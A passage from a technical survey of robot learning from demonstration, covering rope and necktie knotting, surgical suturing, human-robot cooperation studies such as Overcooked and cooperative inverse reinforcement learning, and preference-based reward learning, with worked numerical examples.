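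Sundaresan and colleagues classify 16 of the 17 failures. In ten, the network picked the wrong point on the rope, in three the loop ended up covering the rope's end, and in three the robot pulled the loop out of line. The setup also made the task easier, because the rope started with a loop already in it and a tennis ball on one end made the two ends easy to tell apart. In simulation, removing the ball made the matching much worse.

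In another experiment, the robot received only images of a person rearranging the rope, without action labels. It treated each image as a subgoal and repeatedly moved whichever point on the rope was furthest from its match in the image. To decide whether it had reached a subgoal, it divided the area where the rope's current outline and the outline in the image overlapped by the total area they covered, and compared the result with a hand-tuned threshold of 0.67.

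This measure is harsh for something as thin as a rope. If a straight rope half an inch thick lies 3 mm to one side of its target, the score is about 0.62, although 3 mm doesn't matter when tying a knot. Sundaresan and colleagues found the measure noisy, so they set the threshold fairly low. When the demonstration included crossings, the robot got closer to the first subgoal in 14 of 21 trials, with a median improvement of 30 per cent. For the next subgoal the median improvement was only 4 per cent, and they suspect compounding errors were the cause.

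Recent systems still rely on finding a few important points. *DexKnot* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to knot plastic bags that the robot hasn't seen before, with a small number of human demonstrations. *RoboHitch* reports 42 successes in 50 trials at tying a hitch with the rope used in training. It succeeded in three of five trials with a thicker rope and none of five with a polypropylene rope. The stiffer ropes sprang back after the robot had bent them, which limits how much finding the right place to grasp can help.

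### A necktie from one video

Teleoperating a robot to knot a necktie takes two coordinated arms, suitable equipment and a skilled operator. *TieBot* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) avoided teleoperation by using a single video of a person, filmed with a camera that records colour and depth. However, the video contained no robot actions, and the person's hands hid parts of the tie.

One program fitted a simulated necktie to a demonstration video frame by frame. The simulated cloth couldn't pass through itself, which helped keep the crossings correct where the camera couldn't see them. Six of the resulting shapes served as subgoals, and a simulated robot used reinforcement learning to learn how to move the tie from each shape to the next.

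The demonstration made this search much smaller. The robot chose one or two grasping points from 40 candidates along the middle of the tie, which gives 40 + 780 = 820 options. The program then moved the grasped points to their positions in the next subgoal, so the robot didn't have to learn where to pull.

| Outcome | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Reaches an intermediate subgoal | 30 minus the remaining distance |
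| Misses a subgoal | −30 |
| Completes the knot | 5 |

Peng and colleagues define "reaches" with a separate distance threshold for each subgoal, ranging from 0.9 to 3.0. An intermediate subgoal is therefore worth at least 27 points, over five times as much as the finished knot. This does no harm here because the robot moves on after each pull, and it ends up with 35 fewer points if it misses the final subgoal than if it reaches it. It would be a serious mistake in a task where the robot could stay at a subgoal and collect points.

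Peng and colleagues recommend learning from demonstrations partly because it reduces the need to design rewards by hand. The video supplied the six shapes, which would have been very hard to specify any other way, but people still had to write the formula and choose three constants and six thresholds.

The simulated robot had exact information about the tie, which a real robot lacks. Peng and colleagues therefore trained another policy to imitate the simulated robot from point clouds, using 3,000 simulated examples. On a real two-armed robot, this policy knotted a soft tie in 5 of 10 trials and a stiffer one in 3 of 10. With the soft tie, the failed attempts reached four of the six subgoals on average. Sometimes the ring of fabric crumpled as the robot turned it. In other attempts, the overhead camera couldn't see the narrow end, so the robot had to insert it blindly. The last step in the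 real trials was hard-coded because of hardware limitations.

### Correcting a throw

A flying knot takes about half a second to tie. The hand jerks a hanging rope upwards with a twist to form a loop, then swings so that the loose end flips through it. Suresh and Atkeson (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Rope Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control*, got a robot arm to do this with seven kinds of rope, including a chain and latex tubing. For each kind, the arm started from the same human demonstration on one rope and needed at most ten practice throws.

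The robot first copies the demonstrator's hand as closely as its joints allow. Copying alone wasn't enough to tie the knot, even with the rope used in the demonstration, partly because the arm couldn't match the hand's movements exactly. The demonstration also provides a target for the rope and a follow-through for the arm to imitate after the rope hits itself.

The robot needs that target because success alone is a poor guide. In an earlier version of the paper, *Learning Deformable Object Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control*, Suresh and Atkeson write that a successful flying knot is well defined, but that it is unclear whether one failed throw is closer to success than another. They therefore chose a proxy, the state of the rope at the instant it strikes itself. Instructional videos for people emphasise the same moment. They marked it by hand in the recording, and after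 each throw the program updates the robot's command:

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − M⁻¹(xₖ − x_demo).

Here uₖ is the command for throw k, xₖ is the measured state of the rope at the strike, and x_demo is its state in the demonstration. M is a simplified model of the robot and rope, and its inverse, M⁻¹, estimates which change in the command would account for the error.

The model doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose the tip of the rope is 10 cm too low at the strike, and the model predicts that the tip will rise 2 cm for every centimetre the hand rises. The program raises the hand by 5 cm. If the tip rises only 1.5 cm per centimetre, it is still 2.5 cm too low. The next correction reduces the error to about 0.6 cm, and the one after that to less than 0.2 cm. But if the tip rose 5 cm per centimetre, the first correction would overshoot by 15 cm and the errors would grow. In the experiments, making the modelled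 rope 10 or 100 times less stiff didn't slow the learning, but when it was 1,000 times less stiff, the robot didn't succeed within ten throws.

The robot failed when Suresh and Atkeson used an error measure that gave equal weight to every moment before the strike. It reduced early errors that hardly affected the knot and was left with larger errors at the strike. Behavioural cloning also commonly weights every moment equally, so a clone could have the same problem.

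The reported 100 per cent success rate means the robot learned the knot on all seven ropes within ten throws, not that every throw worked. Once a throw succeeded, the team stopped learning and repeated the command 40 times without a failure. Stopping mattered because further corrections sometimes made a good command worse. The team also used the successful command for each rope as the starting point for every other rope. Of these 42 transfers, 39 succeeded, and 16 of those needed no further learning.

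These results depended on a carefully arranged setup in which each rope started at rest, with a weight on its end and 11 reflective markers for motion-capture cameras to follow. Matching the rope's state at the strike did not guarantee a knot, because the follow-through sometimes untied it and light ropes could catch on the robot's finger. The results show that one demonstration can be enough, but Suresh and Atkeson did not test whether the method works without one.

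### Hundreds of surgical knots

The methods described so far use few demonstrations and a lot of engineering specific to ropes or cloth. Another approach is to record many demonstrations and train a general-purpose network on them. In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this to teach a da Vinci surgical robot to stitch a practice pad. People teleoperated the robot to record 1,890 demonstrations. Knot tying accounted for 952 of them, more than picking up the needle and passing it through the pad combined.

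In 210 of the knot demonstrations, the robot starts from a failure and the person shows how to recover. The team found common failures by running a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations, much as in DAgger.

Even with this much data, SutureBot needed a definition of success. The right gripper must wrap the thread clockwise around the left one, and the left gripper must then pull the loose end tightly through the loop, all within 120 seconds. A robot that made the same knot by wrapping the other way would fail, so the test covers the demonstrated method as well as the result. The test doesn't measure whether the knot would hold in a patient.

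*Learning Sim-Grounded Policies for Bimanual Rope Manipulation from Human Teleoperation Data* (2026) uses 96 teleoperated demonstrations of untangling overhand knots in four ropes, including failed and exploratory moves. Its policy predicts only the first move and does not aim to untangle the rope completely.

### Where the work went

The success rates can't be used to rank these methods because they come from different tests with different starting conditions: tightening a knot in a rope that already has a loop, inserting the end of a necktie, and throwing a flying knot. The work each method required is easier to compare.

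| Method | Human demonstrations | Other data or practice | What people still specified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schulman and colleagues, warping | Very few | None needed for a new rope | How to balance fit against smoothness |
| Van den Berg and colleagues, surgical knot | Several, guided by hand | Repeated runs at rising speeds | Distance from a reference path |
| Sundaresan and colleagues, descriptors | One, with two marked actions | 3,600 simulated images | How to turn matched points into actions |
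| Peng and colleagues, necktie | One video | Practice and 3,000 examples in simulation | The reward, six thresholds and the last real motion |
| Suresh and Atkeson, flying knot | One, with motion capture | Up to ten real throws per rope | The moment to match and a rope model |
| Haworth and colleagues, surgical knot | 952, including 210 recoveries | Networks pretrained on other data, in some versions | The success test and time limit |

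If each surgical demonstration took a minute, recording 952 of them would take about 16 hours, plus the time to reset the thread. That is tedious, but it requires less knowledge of ropes than building a cloth simulator or deciding which instant of a throw matters. However, teaching a new knot may require recording many of the demonstrations again, while Schulman and colleagues could add a knot with a few examples. Freund and colleagues used no demonstrations, but their policies needed a lot of practice in simulation.

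In most of these systems, designers still had to write an error measure, but a demonstration made that easier too. They could measure how far the rope or the gripper was from a recorded example, instead of having to judge how good any tangle of rope was in order to reward partial progress. The flying knot shows that this simpler measure can still fail if it weights the wrong moments.

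## Human-robot cooperation: when the right action depends on the partner

A rope responds to a given pull in much the same way each time, so a robot can learn from practice or a recording what its next pull will do. A person assembling a bookshelf with a robot is less predictable. They may take the screwdriver the robot holds out, refuse it, or already have one.

### What a reward for finishing leaves out

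Suppose the robot gets 1 point when the shelf is finished. It gets that point whether it passes you each screw as you need it or drops them all in your lap. It also gets the point if it grabs a panel out of your hands or takes over the one job you wanted to do yourself.

In the *Learning to Assist* (2026) user study, people built a radio with a robot's help under two settings that differed in how long the robot followed its planned movements before planning again. Every participant finished the radio under both, so a reward for finishing couldn't have distinguished the two settings. The researchers also gave out questionnaires about workload, usability and how fluently the pair had worked.

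Even the division of work is hard to score. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a task in which people and a robot made figures such as a man and a tree. When the system alone divided the work, each partner got seven activities. When participants could say what they wanted, they did 8.7 activities on average, and no two worked in the same pattern. All but two preferred having a say. A reward for sparing people work, or for splitting it evenly, would not have matched what most of these participants wanted.

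People also care about the robot's pace and how much control they keep. In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), over 60 per cent of participants said the robot moved more slowly than they preferred. But a robot that works faster and does more may not please people either. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) cites studies in which people felt that fully autonomous assistance reduced their agency.

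A designer can add terms for such things, but even a small interaction takes some tuning. Hussein, Begum and Petrik, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Dynamics from Demonstrations*, programmed a robot to teach children with autism to return a greeting. The robot says hello and watches for a response. It can then prompt the child, praise the child and finish, or give up. The reward function has just eight numbers, one for each of the four actions when the child has responded and one for each when the child has not.

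Their simplest reward gave 1 point for ending correctly, by praising a child who had responded or giving up on one who hadn't. The resulting policy never prompted anyone and matched the human demonstrator's choices 75 per cent of the time. Giving up on a silent child earned as much as praising one who had answered, and the discount factor of 0.9 meant that even a certain success one step later was worth only 0.9 points. A robot that was 90 per cent sure the child hadn't responded therefore had nothing to gain from a prompt. Adding penalties for mistakes raised the match to 85 per cent, and much heavier penalties, including 60 points for praising a child who hadn't responded, raised it to 91 per cent.

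Hussein and colleagues then inferred rewards from recordings of six college students, who played the pupil while a person controlled the robot remotely. In a test with four new people, the best inferred reward led to the correct action 100 per cent of the time in the greeting task and 90 per cent in an object-naming task, compared with 92 and 85 per cent for the hand-written reward. Two older methods of inverse reinforcement learning did worse than the hand-written reward on both tasks, so the benefit depended on the method. None of the participants in the recordings or the test was a child with autism.

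### Two ways to build a shelf

A reward can include everything that matters and still not determine what the robot should do. Suppose a person and a robot are fixing a shelf. One has to hold the panel while the other drives the screws, and both can do either job equally well. The team gets 1 point if the panel goes on.

| | Person holds the panel | Person drives the screws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot holds the panel | 0 | 1 |
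| Robot drives the screws | 1 | 0 |

If the person drives the screws with probability p, the robot earns p on average by holding the panel and 1 − p by driving the screws. A robot that knows nothing about the person has to assume p is one half, so both choices earn 0.5 on average. Making the reward larger doesn't help, because the two good arrangements still earn the same reward. Trying again may not help either, because both partners might hold the panel the first time and both reach for the screwdriver the next.

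The missing information is about the person. If recordings show that people nearly always take the screwdriver and let their partner hold the panel, the robot should hold the panel. It could also wait to see what this person reaches for. If the delay lowers the reward by 0.1 points, the robot gets 0.9 points instead of 0.5 by waiting, as long as the person isn't waiting too.

The person may also prefer one of the two arrangements. Someone with a sore wrist would rather hold the panel, but the table scores both the same.

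### Four types of co-worker

In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2015), Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined recordings with watching the person working with the robot. An industrial robot held a box while a person brushed its surface, as if refinishing it. The robot had to move and tilt the box into a position that suited the person.

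Fifteen people provided demonstrations. Each specified the robot's actions as well as their own, so a recording shows how one person wanted both partners to act. An algorithm sorted the recordings into types. It represents each type as a table of probabilities for which action follows which, whether the person or the robot performs it. It starts with random tables, assigns each recording to the table that makes it most probable, recalculates the tables from the recordings assigned to them, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. To choose the number of types, the researchers looked for the point at which adding another would no longer make the groups much tighter. The four types they found differed in whether the box went left or right and whether the robot tilted and lowered it.

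For each type, they inferred a reward function with Abbeel and Ng's method of matching feature totals. The robot could then plan for any type of partner, but it still had to work out which type it had. The box had 726 possible combinations of position and tilt, which the robot could observe. The partner's type was hidden, so the robot had to plan over 4 × 726 = 2,904 states. Nikolaidis and colleagues used a mixed-observability Markov decision process, which is a planning problem with some visible and some hidden quantities. In simplified form, the robot updates its estimate after each action by the person:

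new P(type) ∝ P(observed action | type) × old P(type).

Suppose a person is equally likely to want the box on the left or on the right, and they move their hand to the left. If people who want the box on the left do this 80 per cent of the time and the others do it 20 per cent of the time, the probability that this person wants it on the left rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A second move to the left raises it to 94 per cent. Suppose also that the robot gains 1 point for moving the box to the side the person wants and loses 4 for moving it to the other side. At 80 per cent, moving the box left earns 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 points on average, no more than waiting. At 94 per cent it earns about 0.7, so the robot should move the box. Nikolaidis and colleagues compare this to a co-worker who lets you start, recognises what you are doing, and then joins in.

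### The expert's reward and the learned one

Thirty-six new people then did the job from four positions, under three kinds of control. In the first, they told the robot what to do. In the second, the robot planned with rewards written by an expert, who had watched the demonstrations, sorted the demonstrations into four types and adjusted the numbers until the robot's behaviour looked satisfactory. In the third, the robot used the learned types and rewards. The researchers excluded two people who left part of the survey blank and four more at random to keep the groups equal, which left 30.

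Participants rated the robot as more responsive to them when it used the learned rewards than when it used the expert's (p = 0.01). They rated the two versions about equally for intelligence, accuracy and trustworthiness, and felt both anticipated their actions better than the robot they had to command.

| Control of the robot | Average time | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant's spoken commands | 107.4 s | 33.0 s |
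| Expert's types and rewards | 111.4 s | 8.9 s |
| Learned types and rewards | 102.8 s | 8.3 s |

The differences in average time were not statistically significant. Spoken commands were faster from the far-left position, where a few simple movements were enough, and the learned rewards were faster from the far right, where people struggled to work out how to turn the box. Some participants liked not having to work this out, while others preferred to stay in control. People who gave commands quickly tended to prefer giving them.

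This result is encouraging for demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the expert wrote bad rewards. The expert sorted people by each person's position at the end of the task, while the algorithm sorted them by the whole sequence of actions. Nikolaidis and colleagues credit the sorting for the higher rating. An expert who wrote rewards for the algorithm's four types might have done just as well.

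The four types may also reflect differences in situation as much as differences between people, because the researchers told participants where to stand, and their position affected where they wanted the box. Nikolaidis and colleagues expect that the method would need extending for use in homes, where tasks have fewer fixed steps.

Robots can also learn finer habits. *Task Constraint-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes an assembly robot that counts which tool a person uses with each part and which hand they hold it in. It also learns whether they work row by row or from left to right. Writing a reward term for each worker's preferred hand would be tedious, but a few demonstrations can reveal the preference.

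### Self-play in a shared kitchen

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple two-player version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks get in each other's way. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. This reward is obvious without a demonstration, although the researchers added temporary shaping rewards for steps such as putting an onion in a pot.

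The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others with a population of agents. For a third kind, they recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens, split the recordings in half, and trained a model to imitate the players in each half. They then used one model as the practice partner for a reinforcement learning agent and the other as a substitute for an unfamiliar person in the tests.

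The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the stand-in. The agent that had practised with a clone did much better with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, paired each with one kind of agent, and had them play in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation.

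The self-play agents were too specialised. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. When a person started filling the bottom pot, they stood waiting for the person to deal with the soup in the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents relied on everyone going round in a particular direction for each part of the job. When a person went the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave up and moved. The clone-trained agent kept to the short route when fetching soup, but usually followed the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

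Carroll and colleagues explain the problem with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses an option worth 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets only 1 when the partner makes a mistake. Assuming that the other player is perfect is therefore cautious in a competitive game like chess, but reckless in a cooperative task like cooking together.

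Unlike in knot tying, the recordings here showed the agent what its partner was likely to do, and the reward for soup determined how the agent should respond. In simulation, a clone used directly as the robot's policy usually scored higher than the self-play agents but lower than the agent trained with a clone. A mediocre imitation of a person can therefore be more useful as a practice partner than as the robot's policy. The imitation still has to be recognisable. In two kitchens the clones played poorly, and the agents that practised with them gained less.

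### Varied partners and varied kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play might do better if one agent had to learn to cook in many kitchens, because habits that suit only one layout would stop working. Later researchers tried this and also varied the partners.

Fictitious co-play trains a pool of agents by self-play and keeps copies from early, middle and late in their training. A new agent then practises with the whole pool, so its partners range from beginners to experts. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained partners to follow different conventions. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the usual self-play convention worked well in only half of the situations where conventions mattered.

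In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained six partner agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, kept copies from three stages of training, and trained a new agent with all of these copies in other randomly generated kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like after its next action, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move.

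They first tried a game structured much like the shelf example, with two goals and a requirement that both players reach the same one. With new partners and new goal positions, an agent that had trained in varied layouts but only with itself scored about half as much as their agent. Varying the layouts alone had not prevented it from forming habits that new partners didn't share.

In a study, 73 people played Overcooked with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. Zhang and colleagues' agent earned the highest average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. In one analysis with simulated partners, it adapted its plan to their skill. It put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was capable, but when its partner was a beginner, it went to the pot that needed one more onion so that the team would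 complete at least one soup.

This agent learned without any recordings of people, so it is strong evidence that a robot can learn to work with strangers without demonstrations, at least when the reward is clear and simulation takes little compute. But the study with people didn't include an agent that had practised with human clones, so it can't show whether recordings would have helped further.

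A robot can also adapt to a partner's skill and still misunderstand what the partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, which takes many extra moves in that kitchen. An agent trained by fictitious co-play spoiled the player's plan because it had practised only with partners who made onion soup. Zhang and colleagues' partner agents were also all trained to score points, so training in more kitchens wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Designers would still have to think of including partners with goals other than points.

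### An onion that only one partner can inspect

Two partners rarely see the same things. In *Dec-AIRL*, Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) studied a robot and a person sorting onions on opposite sides of a conveyor. Each picks up an onion, turns it to look for blemishes, and puts it in a bin or back on the conveyor. They must avoid reaching for the conveyor at the same time.

The robot can't see the side of the onion that faces the person. If it wrongly concludes that the person's onion is blemished, it will expect them to turn to the bin. It then puts its own onion back on the conveyor just as they do the same. Many methods for learning from teams assume that every partner knows the full state, including the other's judgment of the onion, so a robot trained that way relies on information it won't have in use.

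Dec-AIRL stands for decentralised adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains one policy for each partner, and each policy receives only what that partner can observe. A separate network, the discriminator, tries to distinguish recorded behaviour from behaviour that the policies generate. If D is the probability it gives that a step came from the recordings, the reward for that step is

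R = log D − log(1 − D).

A step that the discriminator rates 90 per cent likely to be human gets a reward of 2.2, one rated 50 per cent likely gets 0, and one rated 10 per cent likely gets −2.2. The policies train to increase this reward, the discriminator trains again on their new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. During training, another network receives the full state and estimates how well the policies are doing. This does no harm, because the robot doesn't need that network once it is working.

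The recordings came from four pairs of people, who each sorted ten batches of ten onions. The recordings included moments when one person paused to let the other reach, so the robot could learn to give way without a hand-written rule. Over 2,304 states of sorting, the Dec-AIRL policy led to 27 clashes, compared with 96 and 153 for two methods that assumed full knowledge.

On a real robot, the improvement was smaller. In an average batch, human pairs threw away all four blemished onions and one good onion. With Dec-AIRL, the robot and its partner left one blemished onion behind and threw away two good ones. The better of the two rival methods left two blemished onions behind. The test had only five sessions per method, with lab members who sorted in a fixed way, so it doesn't show how the robot would perform with someone who works differently from the recorded pairs. Suresh and colleagues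 suggest learning a separate reward for each type of partner, as Nikolaidis and colleagues did.

### Acting well and teaching well

In all these systems, people demonstrated the task or played the game, and the robot made what it could of the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the teaching itself as part of the cooperation. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward,

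R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot knows only which values are possible and how likely each one is.

This keeps a robot that watches you make coffee every morning from wanting coffee itself, as it would if it simply copied your reward function. In the game, the robot wants you to have what you want, and it uses your actions as evidence of what that is. Both players gain when the robot understands θ, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without extra rewards for either.

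The example of paperclips and staples showed that an expert's best action can teach a robot poorly. It also shows exactly when teaching is worthwhile. Let a paperclip be worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If the person makes two paperclips, the robot infers that paperclips are much more valuable and makes 90 more, for a total of 92θ. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51. Making one of each is therefore better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.55), and better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

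Someone making coffee efficiently doesn't open the cupboard with the spare packet if the jar still has coffee in it, but a good teacher does, to show the learner where the packet is. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, an expert on a grid went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration visited a second good place as well. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards in each condition, robots that received teaching demonstrations later did significantly better than robots that watched the expert.

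A computer generated both kinds of demonstration using full information about how the robot would interpret them, whereas a person would have to guess. The theory also assumes that the partners can agree in advance on the best pair of policies. When several pairs are equally good, as in the shelf example, it doesn't cover how two strangers would settle on the same one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

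### Learning a partner's limits on the job

The best way to divide a task may depend on what suits each partner. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) gives the example of a person who unloads a dishwasher with a robot and doesn't trust it with the glasses, while the robot can handle plates most safely. The team's reward is the sum of one term for the task, one for what suits the robot and one for what suits the person. The robot starts with the first two and has to learn the third while they work.

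It assumes that the person chooses sensibly and expects the robot to respond in the best possible way. The probability of a human action a is then

P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β × best team reward possible after a),

where θ is a guess about the person's preferences and β is how reliably they choose. Suppose that, if the person prefers to handle glasses, the best possible team reward is 8 when they take a glass and 6 when they take a fork. If they prefer cutlery, the numbers are the other way round. With β = 1 and no initial opinion, the robot becomes 88 per cent sure that they prefer glasses after they take one, and 98 per cent sure after they take a second.

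Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of this robot with two alternatives in a computer task about clearing away objects. One version sometimes gave up immediate reward to create situations where the person's choice would be more informative. Five people tried all four robots, and the table shows how much of the best possible reward each team earned in the third and final round.

| Robot | Share of the best possible reward |
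| --- | --- |
| Learns the person's part and seeks information | 86% |
| Learns the person's part | 72% |
| Learns one reward for everything | 62% |
| Expects the person to teach | 48% |

The last row is interesting because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that people should teach. Perhaps these five people were only trying to clear the objects, and the robot mistook their ordinary choices for lessons. In simulation, the robot that expected teaching did best when its partner did teach. Five people are far too few to draw a firm conclusion from, and Zhao and colleagues ran no significance tests, but it is still risky to design a robot around how people ought to behave.

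Their formula also covers only what the person wants to do themselves. A person who doesn't trust the robot with glasses presumably also minds if it picks one up, and to capture that, the reward would have to depend on the robot's actions too.

### People behave differently with a robot

Even a perfect recording of two people would not show how either would treat a robot. If a robot replaced one of them, the other might move more cautiously, give way more often or start testing what the robot can do.

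Carroll and colleagues saw people adapt within a single game. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play agents always took the same route with a finished soup, even if someone was standing in the way. Players noticed this and moved aside. The human clones couldn't learn during a game, so tests with them underestimated how well the self-play agents would do with real people. For the same reason, the agent trained with a clone never learned to take advantage of a partner who adapts.

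Recent studies with physical robots have also found that people change as they interact with the robot. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, classified people by how hard they pulled on an object and which hand they used, and found that their behaviour changed over repeated handovers. A robot that releases its grip at the right moment for a first-time user may therefore mistime the release for the same person later. In the soft-robot study, participants' confidence in the robot's strength rose more than people's confidence in a human partner had in an earlier study, and the final levels were similar. Recordings from the first few minutes could therefore show a wariness that soon disappears.

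One response is for the robot to keep learning while it works with a person. In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), 32 people shared a painting task with four versions of a robot, for seven rounds each. Participants rated the robot significantly better for fluency and for staying out of their way when it adapted to where they moved.

Carroll and colleagues also suggest recording people with the current robot, retraining the model of the person on those recordings, and repeating the process. This resembles DAgger but is harder because people, unlike a racing track, may change how they treat the robot after each round of retraining, so the designer can't be sure that the latest recordings still describe them.

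## Alternatives to demonstration: comparisons, corrections and rewards written by language models

Demonstration is the harder option when the person can't get the robot to do the task. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had 15 people steer a seven-jointed robot arm from a keyboard. Such controls often offer fewer directions of movement than the arm has. Many participants struggled, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot".

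Demonstration has limits even when the controls are good. Nobody can use their own body to show a four-legged robot how to run, and a person who folds a shirt by teleoperation will probably be slower than the robot could be. People may also want a robot to act differently from themselves. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people did not want a self-driving car to drive as aggressively as they did, so a car that copied their driving accurately would not have been what they wanted.

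A person who can't give a good demonstration can often still choose the better of two attempts, step in when the robot goes wrong, or describe the task in words.

### One demonstration, then questions

A choice between two trajectories is usually easy to make, but it gives the robot at most one bit of information. A demonstration says much more about what the person wants, though less precisely. Palan and colleagues therefore use a demonstration to get a rough estimate of the reward and comparisons to refine it. As in most inverse reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the features and the robot learns their weights, w. After a demonstration, the estimate is

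P(w | demonstration) ∝ exp(β w · Φ(demonstration)) × P(w),

where Φ is the total of each feature over the trajectory and β is how reliably the person demonstrates. The robot then shows the person two trajectories, A and B, and updates the estimate with the answer:

new P(w) ∝ P(answer | w) × old P(w), where P(A | w) = exp(w · Φ(A)) / [exp(w · Φ(A)) + exp(w · Φ(B))].

Suppose an arm has to reach past a box and there are only two possible reward functions: a "direct" one that mostly rewards a short path, and a "careful" one that mostly rewards keeping clear of the box. The person's demonstration has a return of 2 under the direct reward and 1 under the careful one. If β = 1 and the two rewards start out equally probable, the demonstration makes the direct reward e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the careful one, which gives it a probability of 73 per cent. The robot then shows the person a straight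 path and a detour. Their returns are 3 and 1 under the direct reward, and 1 and 2 under the careful one. A person would therefore choose the detour 12 per cent of the time under the direct reward and 73 per cent of the time under the careful one. If the person chooses the detour, the probability of the careful reward rises from 27 to 69 per cent. This one answer outweighs the demonstration, which is desirable if the person went near the box only because the keyboard was awkward to use.

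### Questions a person can answer

The robot also has to choose which trajectories to show. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that needs to know how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Splitting the range in half would mean asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1, which nobody could answer. Their method gives each question the value

H(answer) − average of H(answer | w),

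where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the likely rewards. For two identical clips, both terms are one bit, so the question is worth nothing. An earlier method would have rated it as highly as any question could be. If half the likely rewards clearly favour one clip and half clearly favour the other, the question is worth a full bit.

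The method can also subtract a penalty for the person's time from the value of each question, and stop when no question is worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people demonstrate, collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as collecting them afterwards. A demonstration is equally informative either way, but the robot can ask better questions once it has seen one.

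In tests with a simulated person, one demonstration and ten comparisons gave as good an estimate of the reward as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in a reaching task. Three demonstrations worked less well than one in the reaching task, where good demonstrations were harder to produce.

In a study by Palan and colleagues, 15 participants taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person used two systems. One applied inverse reinforcement learning to five demonstrations, and the other used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward, then ran both policies on the robot in a new layout. Participants thought the robot taught with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that system for future use (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find it significantly easier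 to use. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so each participant waited more than 11 minutes in total.

The robot taught only by demonstration often didn't try to reach the goal. Its learned reward put so much weight on avoiding the block that, when the block was closer than in training, staying away scored better. Hand-written driving rewards can keep a car parked in the same way, so inferring a reward doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training layouts would have helped. The five demonstrations were also given by keyboard, and guiding the robot by hand might have narrowed the gap.

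In a later study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people in simulation and 12 with the real arm found the new method's questions easier to answer than the earlier method's. But comparisons, like the trajectory alignment coefficient, cover only trajectories that somebody has seen. The person also has to notice how the clips differ, and one of Palan's participants found it hard to tell which trajectory avoided a collision better.

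### Correcting the robot and marking its attempts

A person can also let an imperfect robot try the task and respond to what it does. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The company's post about the work (Physical Intelligence, 2025) compares the training to how a person learns to assemble boxes, first being shown the basics, then having mistakes corrected, and then practising.

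The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then from more demonstrations of the target task. A little practice then improves this policy, which learned mainly from people, so the proportions are the reverse of those in spiced self-play. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step before the last, then 0 if the attempt succeeded or a large penalty if it failed. Without a large penalty, the robot could get a higher total reward by failing early than by completing the task, as it could in knot tying.

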